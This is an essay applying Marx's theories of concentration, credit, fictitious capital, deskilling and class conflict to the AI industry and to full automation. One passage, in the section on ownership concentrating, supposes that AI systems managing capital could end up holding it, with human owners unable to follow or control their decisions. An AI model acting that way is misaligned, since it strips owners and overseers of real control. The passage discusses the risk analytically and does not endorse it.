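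Marx expected large firms to outcompete small ones because they usually produce more cheaply. The smallest investment needed to run a normal business also rises as technology advances. Owners who cannot afford it crowd into trades that big industry has not yet fully taken over, where competition ruins many of them. Credit speeds this up because banks and stock markets collect small savings from across society and put them at the disposal of a few large firms. Marx remarked that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few individual fortunes to grow large enough to build one, but joint-stock companies raised the money almost at once.

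### How concentrated the AI industry is

The minimum investment in AI has risen quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026), a Marxist study of the industry's finances, puts the cost of training OpenAI's models at about $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023. Projections for later models run from $500 million to $1 billion. A developer that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $10 per customer if it has 100 million customers, and $100 if it has 10 million.

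Companies produced nearly 90% of notable new AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, and universities have largely stopped competing. Few companies can afford the data centres. Meta alone expected to invest between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Timcke counts only six leading Western developers of the underlying models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

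These companies also own parts of one another and depend on one another's orders. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which equaled OpenAI's valuation at the time.

Such ties can make sales look sounder than they are. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. In effect, the chipmaker has traded the chips for a stake in the developer. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

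There is also evidence against Marx's prediction. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by mid-2026 investors valued it at about $965 billion. Its programming tool, Claude Code, went from no sales to an annual rate of $1 billion within six months. Cursor, which builds programming software on top of other companies' models, reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. Marx allowed for new firms, but he probably would not have expected one to catch up with the world's largest companies so fast. However, Anthropic used other people's money to do this, which is consistent with his account of credit.

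Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle to monopoly. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The best are Chinese and lag some months behind the leading proprietary models. Timcke argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, since customers will not pay much more for a model that is only slightly better. They do less to spread the ownership of data centres, because someone still has to own the computers that run them.

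Falling prices benefit customers and reduce the developers' profits, but in Marx's account price cutting is also how large firms drive out small ones. Early in a price war, it would be hard to tell whether six developers would survive or two.

A few companies could also dominate an industry while millions of people owned their shares, for instance through pension funds. Marx discussed this possibility in *The Role of Credit in Capitalist Production*, a chapter of volume III. He observed that joint-stock companies turn the capitalist who runs the business into a manager of other people's money, and the owner into someone who only collects a return. Pension savers, like these owners, receive some of the profits but have almost no say in what the company does, and most own very little.

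Trammell and Patel report who owned the publicly traded shares held by American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The average household in the top 1% therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

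### Why ownership could keep concentrating under full automation

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

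They expect the Gini coefficient for income to rise well above 0.75, because people own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares would gain much more from automation, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9.

Inequality could then keep growing because the rich save a larger share of their income. Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. If one reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%, their fortunes grow by 16% and 8% a year. After 50 years the first family is about 36 times as rich as the second. The falling return on capital currently limits such gaps, but Trammell and Patel think it would stop doing so once machines no longer needed workers.

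Large investors also tend to earn higher returns. Good financial advice has fixed costs that large investors can easily afford. Between 1980 and 2010, the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Some of the best investments are also closed to the public. Young companies often grow fastest while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

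Trammell and Patel attribute this increase mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders cannot easily value. A company that explained its methods to the public would give away its advantage, but it can show them to a large investor in confidence. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, companies would have even less reason to sell shares to everyone else.

New fortunes currently displace some old ones, since founders don't have to be born rich. That would end if AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs and existing owners kept the proceeds. Heirs could still squander a fortune, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent this. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

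The argument about saving is stronger than the one about returns. It holds even if everyone earns the same return, as long as some families keep saving more than others. Dividing fortunes among heirs, as Marx described, would make little difference at such growth rates. If the first family split its fortune among three children, each would need only about seven and a half years to match their parents' wealth. The gap in returns, however, could close. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might make private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, and that Microsoft shareholders already own a little of OpenAI.

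A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay raised the most serious objection, arguing that AI systems rather than today's rich would end up with the capital. Fast technological change creates new kinds of assets, and people cannot simply buy a share of everything if they do not know what is valuable. AI systems would know more about this than people, so the human share of capital could fall to almost nothing.

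This objection accepts that ownership would concentrate and disputes only who the owners would be. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers would invest faithfully for their clients. But Marx described a separation of ownership from management, which would be extreme if the managers were AI systems whose decisions the owners could not follow. Courts might still recognise the owners' shares long after the owners had lost any practical control. Whether this would happen depends on how well people can control AI systems, which we cannot learn from a model of saving.

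### Fictitious capital

Most of the wealth in these figures consists of shares, whose price depends on future income. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, Marx called such tradable claims fictitious capital. If the interest rate is 5%, a right to receive £100 a year sells for £2,000, because lending £2,000 at 5% would also bring in £100 a year. The buyer regards the £2,000 as capital whether or not any factory or machine backs the claim.

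Marx's clearest case is government debt. The state may have spent the borrowed money years ago, but the lender can still sell the bond. Shares usually represent a real railway or mine, but Marx insisted that the capital does not exist twice, once as the railway and again as the shares.

The price of a share can therefore change while the railway stays the same. Suppose a £100 share pays £5 a year when the interest rate is 5%. If the payment doubles to £10, the share is worth £200. If the payment stays at £5 but the interest rate rises to 10%, it is worth £50. "Fictitious" does not imply fraud, and a modern investor would value the share in the same way. Only Marx's further claim that the payments come from surplus value depends on the labour theory of value.

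Marx argued that a nation is not "one cent poorer" when its share prices collapse, unless production has stopped or real resources have been wasted. In one week of November 2026, companies on America's Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices then partly recovered. By Marx's reasoning, the fall itself did not make the country poorer, because it had the same data centres and engineers throughout.

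Timcke applies the idea to AI developers, whose valuations assume profits that they have yet to make. He writes that OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, on revenue of $12 billion, implies that investors expect revenue to grow 25-fold or profit margins to expand dramatically. This overstates the growth required. If investors want 5% a year, $300 billion has to produce a profit of $15 billion. A company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit would need revenue of $60 billion, five times what OpenAI had. The same calculation for Anthropic, and for investors who want 10%, gives:

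| | Valuation | Annual revenue | Revenue needed for a 5% return | Revenue needed for a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $300 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $193 billion | $386 billion |

By mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue had passed the level that its 2025 valuation required in either column, so that valuation was not obviously speculative. However, Timcke reports that computing costs had been absorbing the developers' gains, so a 25% profit margin had yet to be achieved. The newer valuation requires revenue to grow another four- to eightfold, and more if profits take many years.

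### How credit feeds a boom

Marx thought that people take greater risks with borrowed money than with their own. In a boom, each firm also relies on payments from others. A spinner can pay the cotton broker only if the weaver pays the spinner, and the weaver has to sell the cloth first. If sales slow anywhere, several firms need cash at once, just as lenders become cautious.

New loans can hide the problem for a while if borrowers use them to pay old debts. In *Money-Capital and Real Capital*, Marx wrote that business "always appears almost excessively sound right on the eve of a crash". He noted that bankers and merchants in Britain congratulated one another on their prosperity a month before the crisis of August 1857.

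Timcke and Elliot Goodell Ugalde, a doctoral student in political economy, both think that AI is the latest boom of this kind and that its cause lies outside the AI industry. They believe companies and investors have accumulated more capital than they can profitably invest in ordinary production. In *The AI bubble isn't new* (Queen's University), Ugalde argues that years of low interest rates and pandemic support left companies with spare money, much of which went into a few technology firms. He uses the geographer David Harvey's term "spatio-temporal fix" to explain how AI absorbs this money. Data centres, chip factories and mines give investors new places to put their capital, and promises of future profit delay the point at which they find out whether they were right.

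Timcke adds reasons why the profits may never arrive. Developers spend enormous sums before they sell anything, and competition then pushes prices down towards the cost of answering one more question, which he puts at close to zero. But he also reports that OpenAI loses money on each request. These are different problems, because more customers would help to pay for the training if answers cost almost nothing, but would add to the losses if every answer loses money.

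The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes a similar danger without using Marx's theory. It calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar, the Bank expects the hyperscalers, the large technology companies that run the biggest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings.

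Wider definitions give larger figures. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt in general, and a separate measure from the US Federal Reserve that exceeds $680 billion.

Some of the obligations do not appear as debt on the technology companies' books. Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data centre. A separate firm set up for the purpose borrows the money and builds it, and the technology company signs a long lease and promises to cover the lenders' losses. The technology company has borrowed nothing, but it owes the rent even if its AI products fail. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase agreements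 and guarantees, so it is not a forecast of losses.

The Bank of England also reports that AI investment has supported global growth and that the British financial system has been resilient. It is concerned that investors might lower their expectations of AI revenue while many lenders are exposed to the same few companies. This would be dangerous whether profit came from unpaid labour, scarce chips or engineering.

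### A Marxist crisis or an ordinary bubble

A crash in AI shares would not show that Timcke and Ugalde were right, because an ordinary bubble could also end in one. An ordinary bubble requires only that investors expect too much from a new technology and borrow to buy into it. The Marxist account adds that investors turned to AI because they could not earn enough elsewhere, so the best evidence for it would come from the rest of the economy.

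If the world had more capital than it could profitably use, lenders would be competing for borrowers and interest rates should be low. Marx himself associated idle money with low interest rates. Ugalde's explanation suited the years of cheap credit better than it suits 2026. The Bank reports that borrowing costs have risen around the world, and suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates by adding to the demand for capital. Energy prices and government debt have also raised borrowing costs, so the rise does not settle the question, but it is not what we would expect from a glut of capital.

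If profits outside AI had been falling for years before the boom, investors would have had a reason to gamble on something new. Estimates of the rate of profit are too disputed to show whether profits were falling.

Marx wrote that the ultimate cause of all real crises was the "poverty and restricted consumption of the masses". Disappointing AI revenue would support his explanation if AI worked well but the businesses using it had too few buyers because wages had fallen. An ordinary bubble would be enough to explain the shortfall if AI turned out to be less useful than investors had hoped, or if competition passed most of the benefit to customers. If competition were the reason, investors could lose heavily even though the technology made everyone else better off.

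Timcke's own forecast is too broad to help much, because nearly any bad outcome for investors would fit it. He expects gradual takeovers, a sudden crash or a regulated industry that resembles a public utility, all with heavy losses of capital. More specifically, he warns that losses could spread beyond AI because the industry needs far more capital than the internet start-ups of the 1990s did. But the Bank of England also expects contagion, for its own reasons, so even a general financial crisis would fit both accounts.

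The recovery might distinguish the two explanations better. After an ordinary bubble, investment should revive once lenders have absorbed their losses, because other industries still offer good returns. If capital in general was earning too little, investment should stay weak until bankruptcies have reduced the value of equipment across the economy, which is how Marxists think a crisis restores the rate of profit. For example, a data centre that cost $10 billion and earns $600 million a year after all costs has a return of 6%. If its owner goes bankrupt and a rival buys it for $3 billion, the same $600 million is a return of 20%.

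The buyer would have to be someone who still had cash. Marx called the fall in share prices during a crisis a "potent means of centralising fortunes", which would also be true after an ordinary bubble. AI equipment may make the process harsher than it was for railways because chips lose value so quickly. A railway company's creditors could wait years for a better price, but the owner of a bankrupt data centre would have to sell soon or be left with obsolete machines.

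## Control of work and ownership of knowledge

Owning a machine can also give an employer control over the people who work with it. In chapter 15 of *Capital*, Marx argued that a worker's skill passes into the machine along with the tool. A craftsman uses a tool at his own speed, but in the factory, Marx wrote, the machine "makes use of" the worker. The engine sets the pace, so the employer can swap one worker for another without stopping production. One of Marx's examples was the ribbon loom, which a boy with no experience could run by moving a rod back and forth.

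Marx thought that mechanized factories still needed a small group of skilled engineers and mechanics, some of them scientifically trained. Most other workers minded the machines or, if they were children, supplied them with material. Marx quoted employers who told their workers that a common labourer could learn the job in six months.

Control of the pace became more important after Parliament limited the working day. Mill owners ran their machines faster and gave each worker more machines to watch. According to a speech in the House of Commons in 1863, one person with two helpers used to tend two looms, but now one person tended three looms alone.

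Marx also called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told an official commission that he had introduced self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. He cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

It is hard to tell from this how much control mattered, because machines that raised profits so much would have been worth buying even without a strike. A case in which an employer paid extra for a machine to weaken a union would be better evidence. In *Marx on AI* (2026), the economics writer Chris Dillow cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who described employers using expensive machinery to break unions.

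### Paying for each skill separately

Employers can also weaken skilled workers without machinery, by dividing up their work. The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) that this saves money. A worker who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even while the worker does the easier parts. If the job is divided, the employer can buy only as much of each skill as each part requires.

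Babbage's example was pin-making. A pound of pins took ten people about 7.7 hours of work in total. Attaching the heads took four of those hours, and the women who did it earned 1 shilling and 3 pence a day. Whitening the pins took a man about six minutes, and he earned 6 shillings a day. If he had done every step as quickly as the others did, the labour cost of a pound of pins would have risen from 13 pence to 46.

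The principle applies to mental labour too. After the French Revolution, the government wanted a huge set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony divided the calculations among three groups. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into numbers. Between 60 and 80 people did the rest by adding and subtracting. Nine tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Babbage expected his calculating engine, an early design for a mechanical computer, to replace this last group entirely.

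A modern law firm could use AI in the same way. Suppose a legal opinion takes ten hours, of which two require a senior lawyer's judgement and eight are routine searching and summarising. If a senior lawyer does everything at $200 an hour, the opinion costs $2,000. If a junior does the routine work at $50 an hour, the cost falls to $800. If AI does the routine work for $20 in total, the cost falls to $420. The senior lawyer's remaining work is more demanding, so Babbage's principle does not make every job simpler. But the junior loses both the job and the practice needed to become a senior lawyer.

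### Braverman and the deskilling debate

The American Marxist Harry Braverman revived Babbage's principle in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which criticised the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor. In the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's summary of the argument in *Vectors for Workers* (2025), managers first collect what workers know and reduce it to rules. They move the planning into a separate department, then use their monopoly of this knowledge to prescribe each step of the work. Braverman thought employers ultimately wanted to depend on no worker's skill, so that they could easily replace anyone. His claim that capitalism steadily removes skill and judgement from most jobs, in offices as well as factories, became known as the deskilling thesis.

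Cohen writes in *A Labour Process to Nowhere* that commentary on Braverman became almost universally hostile after some initial enthusiasm. The sociologist Chris Smith describes several of the objections in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*. Michael Burawoy, who worked in the Chicago machine shop he studied, found that managers relied on workers' consent more than on coercion, and that workers made a game of their output. Strict control can also be expensive and counterproductive. Braverman's account fits Britain and the United States better than it fits Germany, which had apprenticeships, or Japan, where large firms offered more job security in return for more say over how they used their staff. Feminist critics pointed out that skilled men had often protected their position by keeping women out, so the decline of a craft was not a loss for everyone.

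The strongest evidence against the deskilling thesis comes from surveys. Smith cites a 2013 review by Duncan Gallie, which found strong evidence that workers' skills had been rising. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) also found weaknesses in the methods Braverman's followers used to study the computerisation of clerical work.

Case studies and surveys can disagree about skills because they measure different things. Suppose machine-minders replace the craftsmen in one industry, while the craftsmen's children become nurses and programmers. A study of that industry finds deskilling, but a national survey finds that skills have risen. The survey is better evidence about the whole workforce, and the case study about what happened to the craftsmen.

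Part of Braverman's argument still holds, because Gallie also found that rising skills did not necessarily give employees more influence at work. A job can therefore become more skilled while managers keep control of it, directly or through software.

### Skill and control in work with AI

Earlier computers mostly helped highly skilled workers and replaced people in routine jobs. Deranty and Corbin (2022) explain in their research review, *Artificial Intelligence and work*, that AI may not follow this pattern because much professional work is also routine, while jobs such as cleaning and gardening are hard to automate.

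Within an occupation, AI often helps beginners most. Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that AI has produced significant productivity gains, particularly for novices. Suppose a beginner completes 10 tasks a day and an expert 20, and AI raises these numbers to 14 and 21. The expert is now only 1.5 times as productive as the beginner, so an employer has less reason to pay double for experience. Gains that help beginners can therefore also support Marx's view that machines level out differences in skill.

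Beginners who use AI may also learn less. Shen and Tamkin tested this with software developers using a programming library that was new to them. According to Scientific American, 52 engineers took part; all could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports that the AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI.

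This was a single basic task, so it does not show how much developers would learn over a year of using AI. It also does not show whether experienced people lose skills they already have. Scientific American reports on a medical study whose researchers think this can happen, arguing that clinicians who constantly use AI tools can become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without them. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who co-wrote the study, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

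ADP payroll data show employers hiring fewer beginners and more experienced staff in occupations exposed to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly turned beginners into near-experts. One explanation is that AI does the simplest parts of the work by itself, as Babbage hoped his engine would, although the Danish evidence leaves AI's role in the decline in beginners' hiring uncertain. Firms that stop training beginners may later lack people who can check the AI's work. But training is expensive and a trained worker can leave for a rival, so each firm would prefer others to pay for it.

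Employers can also use software to control work without changing how much skill it requires. Under algorithmic management, a program assigns tasks, sets the pace or rates the results. Dillow cites Peter Skott and Frederick Guy's finding that security cameras and barcode scanners let firms monitor low-skill workers more closely and so weakened those workers' position. He also mentions an Amazon warehouse where robots bring goods to the people who pack them. One packer told the journalist Sarah O'Connor of feeling "more like a machine than ever". The complaint resembles Marx's account of factory work, but we can't tell from one packer's experience how common it is.

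*Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026), the opening essay of a journal issue on Braverman's book, gives further examples. Robert Ovetz, a contributor to the issue, argues that teaching software and generative AI give university managers control over course design and help them use replacement staff during strikes. Another contributor, Satomi Mikamoto, studies food manufacturing in Japan and asks what happens when AI plans production. Managers themselves could then lose the monopoly of knowledge that Braverman described, and control would pass to whoever owns the software and sets its goals.

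### The Fragment on Machines

Ten years before *Capital*, Marx considered a more extreme case in the part of his *Grundrisse* notebooks now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. He argued that a machine contains both the skill of the workers it replaces and the science and experience that a whole society has accumulated, which the machine's owner gets free of charge. When this shared knowledge becomes a direct force in production, Marx calls it the "general intellect". The worker steps aside and becomes a "watchman and regulator", much like a programmer who supervises AI agents.

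Marx concluded that labour time would stop being a sensible measure of wealth. Suppose 100 hours of work used to produce 100 shirts and now produce 10,000. If we ignore the value the machines pass on, the shirts' total value under the labour theory of value is 100 hours in both cases, although there are a hundred times as many shirts. Output now depends mainly on science, but on Marx's account the owners still profit only from the hours people work. Capitalism therefore reduces the labour needed for each shirt while still treating labour as the source of wealth. Marx thought society could instead use the hours saved to give everyone time for art, science and their own development.

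Some recent writers think this change has already begun. According to Kosar's *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work* (2024), Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* (2015) argues that information technology removes labour from production, undermines prices and encourages exchange outside markets. Mason concludes that capitalism is already dissolving. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) agrees that automation is destroying jobs, and proposes universal basic services, central planning and cooperatives to complete the transition.

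Kosar objects that Marx did not predict an automatic exit from capitalism. The *Grundrisse* is a set of working notes from before Marx had settled the concepts he used in *Capital*. In the passage that Mason relies on, Marx also says that capital goes on measuring wealth by labour time even as this makes less and less sense. *Marx against Marx*, a close reading of the *Fragment*, adds that the *Fragment* is mainly about machinery as fixed capital, not the general intellect, and that it fits poorly with the rest of Marx's thought.

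The text supports Kosar. Marx wrote a few pages later that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", which would require them to act. But the objection applies more to Mason than to Bastani, whose proposals a government would have to carry out.

Kosar's own forecast, that automation will keep drawing more people into wage labour, is less convincing. He points out that Amazon's workforce grew from about 24,000 in 2010 to over 1.5 million in 2023 while the company installed hundreds of thousands of robots. Worldwide, the number of workers rose from about one billion in 1990 to more than 1.75 billion in 2021. But in those years machines still left a great deal of work for people. Kosar rules out full automation under capitalism on the grounds that only labour power produces surplus value, so his argument depends on the labour theory of value.

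Mason's argument has a different problem when applied to AI. Shared knowledge can be almost free while the means of using it remain private property, as with open-weight models.

### Who owns what AI learns from workers

Pasquinelli argues that inventors have usually designed machines by imitating how people had already divided the work. Marx described the same process in the *Fragment*, where employers divide a job until each worker's movements are so mechanical that a mechanism can take over. In Pasquinelli's theory, AI does this for society as a whole. Developers train it on text, images and other records of how people work and communicate, and they pay online workers small sums to label some of the data. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation", because the training process finds the patterns that an engineer once had to find by studying the job.

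This explains why AI companies want so much human data. It explains less about systems that improve by trial and error, such as a chess program that plays against itself or a coding agent that learns from whether its program passes a test. Pasquinelli also argues that AI still depends on new human material because models get worse when developers train them on AI output. He thinks this is already making language models' results inconsistent. The rising success rates of OpenAI's agents during 2026 suggest otherwise.

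If AI contains workers' knowledge, those workers may have a claim to some of the income from it. Pasquinelli describes that income as a monopoly rent, which companies receive because they control access to knowledge that other people produced. Dillow quotes the writer Cory Doctorow as saying that companies sell AI to bosses as a way to package workers' skill and judgement in an obedient machine.

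AI developers can reply that copying knowledge does not take it away from anyone, and that human programmers also learn from other people's code without paying them. But workers can keep everything they know and still lose the income from it. Marx compared a worker whose skill a machine has taken over to paper money that the government has withdrawn from circulation. Employers can add that they have already paid for whatever their staff wrote at work, but someone who agreed to write code for a wage did not necessarily agree to train a replacement.

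A claim to payment for knowledge used to train AI can be worth much more to a small group of specialists than to each member of the public. If a developer shared $10 billion a year among a billion people whose writing it had used, each would receive $10 a year. If an employer recorded 100 specialists at work and used the recordings to train a system that saved $5 million a year, an equal share of the saving would be $50,000 a year each. Until the system was ready, the specialists could also bargain by refusing to be recorded. A writer who withdraws one article has no such power, so a tax on AI companies would probably do more for the general public than individual payments.

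Dillow thinks that discussions of technology often go wrong by asking how "we" should use it. His September 2026 essay responds to O'Connor and two other authors who write as if everyone made these decisions together. In his view, capitalists make most of them in their own interests, and a worker who seems to be controlled by an algorithm is really working for the people who own it.

Dillow is right that most workers have little say in which systems their employers buy, but competition also limits the employers' choice. If replacing or monitoring skilled staff is cheaper, an employer who would rather do neither faces the same pressure as the rivals of the first firm to adopt a machine in Marx's account. A law can relieve that pressure by binding every firm at once, as the limit on the working day did, although the mill owners responded by speeding up their machines.

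## Class conflict when workers are no longer needed

Marx and Engels, in *The Communist Manifesto*, credited the English law that limited factory hours to organised workers, who had taken advantage of divisions among their rulers. They expected the same kind of organisation to end private ownership of the means of production. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Industry brings workers together in large numbers.
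2. These workers come to share the same interests.
3. Owners depend on their labour, so workers can stop production.
4. Once organised, workers will use this power to take over the means of production instead of settling for better terms.

In the *Manifesto*, workers first fight their own employers, and some smash machines or burn down factories. Machinery then evens out differences in skill and pay, so workers in different trades come to have the same complaints. They form unions in response. Marx and Engels admitted that competition for jobs kept breaking these unions up and that most victories were temporary. They thought the lasting gain from each fight was a larger union. This account does not depend on the labour theory of value.

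### Whether AI unites workers

The people who prepare data for AI are scattered across the world, unlike cotton mill workers, who worked in the same building by the hundreds. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, draws on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's research in Kenya, the Philippines, Venezuela and Madagascar. Data workers there label examples and rate models' answers, often for a few cents a task and without a contract. Pompougnac says AI companies record this spending as infrastructure costs instead of wages, which hides the size of the workforce and prevents collective bargaining. He cites a World Bank estimate of hundreds of millions of workers, but that estimate covers online gig work in general.

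Scattered workers can still organise. The *Manifesto* claimed that railways let workers achieve in a few years the unity that had taken medieval townspeople centuries, and the internet lets workers communicate faster than railways did. But the internet also lets a company move work to another country within hours, which a mill owner could not do.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Marxism, AI and Der Spiegel's fear of revolution* (2026) argues that AI is giving workers more interests in common because engineers and graduates, whose degrees no longer guarantee a career, now face the same insecurity as factory workers. The article responds to an August cover story in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which showed Marx's portrait with the headline "Marx sensed it". It criticizes the magazine for interviewing laid-off tech workers and unemployed graduates but nobody from a warehouse or a car plant.

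The evidence that workers share a common interest is weak so far. In the ADP payroll data, beginners in exposed occupations are losing ground while their experienced colleagues are not. Some workers also depend on AI for their jobs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc in which employees of AI companies and their suppliers side with the owners against people AI has displaced.

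The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen doubted the unity of the working class long before ChatGPT. According to a review of his work in New Left Review, he argued that the working class was not a majority within or across countries. Western workers had split into distinct and fairly well-off groups, most people in the developing world still farmed, and international companies could hire and dismiss groups of workers at will.

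### When owners no longer need workers

Full automation would remove the third premise completely. This matters because the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, defines exploitation as having three parts: one group is better off because another is worse off, the first group keeps the second away from productive resources, and the first takes the fruits of the second's labour. If only the first two hold, he calls the result "nonexploitative economic oppression".

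Exploiters need the people they exploit, which gives those people some power. Workers are "conscious agents, not robots", as Wright puts it, so they control how hard they work, and employers have to pay for supervision. Oppressors who do not need the labour of the people they oppress face no such limit. Wright gives the example of European settlers, who took indigenous people's land in both South Africa and North America but relied on their labour in farms and mines only in South Africa. He argues that settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide because they did not need indigenous people's labour.

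The owners of a fully automated economy would be in the same position as the North American settlers. They could keep other people away from the machines without taking any labour from them, so by Marx's definition they would exploit nobody. The workers in Marx's factory had a grievance against the owner and could shut the factory down by refusing to work. People without capital in an automated economy might have a much greater grievance, but they would have no work to withhold. Marx's theory of exploitation would therefore no longer identify anyone with the power to carry out his revolution.

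The *Manifesto* defines the proletariat as people who "find work only so long as their labour increases capital". By that definition, full automation would abolish the proletariat without a revolution. Kosar points out that Marx lived through one of the largest expansions of the working class in history, so he did not consider in detail the possibility of capitalism without workers.

### Why rulers gave workers the vote

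Workers have gained from their rulers' fear of revolt as well as from their own power to strike. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution, even though the new voters would then tax them. A promise of future generosity would not have been enough, they argue, because poorer people would not have believed it.

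In their model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some years, for instance when they are well organised. A revolution destroys part of the economy, and the poor share the rest. The elite can prevent a revolution with temporary payments or by giving everyone the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes.

Suppose 80 poor people earn £20 each and 20 rich people earn £120. The highest workable tax is 25%, because above that people hide their income, and the government shares the revenue equally. A revolution would destroy 55% of the economy. If people care as much about later years as about this one, a poor person can expect:

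| What happens | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite shares nothing | £20 |
| The elite pays only when revolt is possible, one year in ten | £20.50 |
| Revolution | £22.50 |
| The elite pays only when revolt is possible, eight years in ten | £24 |
| The poor have the vote and tax the rich every year | £25 |

If the poor can revolt only one year in ten, they know that payments will soon stop, so they revolt unless they get the vote. If they can revolt eight years in ten, payments are enough to prevent revolt. A stronger workers' movement can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state instead of democracy.

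British history broadly fits the model. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for extending the vote: that elites' values changed, that rival factions wanted new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three played some part, but that fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

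Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether the threat of revolution led European governments to widen voting rights between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in a neighbouring country would frighten a government even if nothing had changed at home. They found robust evidence consistent with the theory, and some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights.

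This weakens Marx's fourth premise, because owners can give away enough to make revolution unattractive. It also means that people who lose the power to strike may still have some power, since unemployed people can revolt too. Automated police and armies would threaten that power more directly. If revolt were never possible, the elite in the example would have no reason to share anything.

Automation could also make the vote less valuable. If AI companies could easily move abroad, the highest workable tax might fall to 10%. A poor person in a democracy would then receive £22, less than the £22.50 from a revolution, so extending the vote would no longer prevent one.

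### States that do not need their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. A government that taxes wages benefits from good schools, but it would have much less reason to fund them if most of its revenue came from AI companies.

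Their model is the rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its people's work. Such states often, but not always, neglect their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

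Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a credible threat and built a welfare state to prevent a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect plots early and cheap drones could defeat an uprising. They think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

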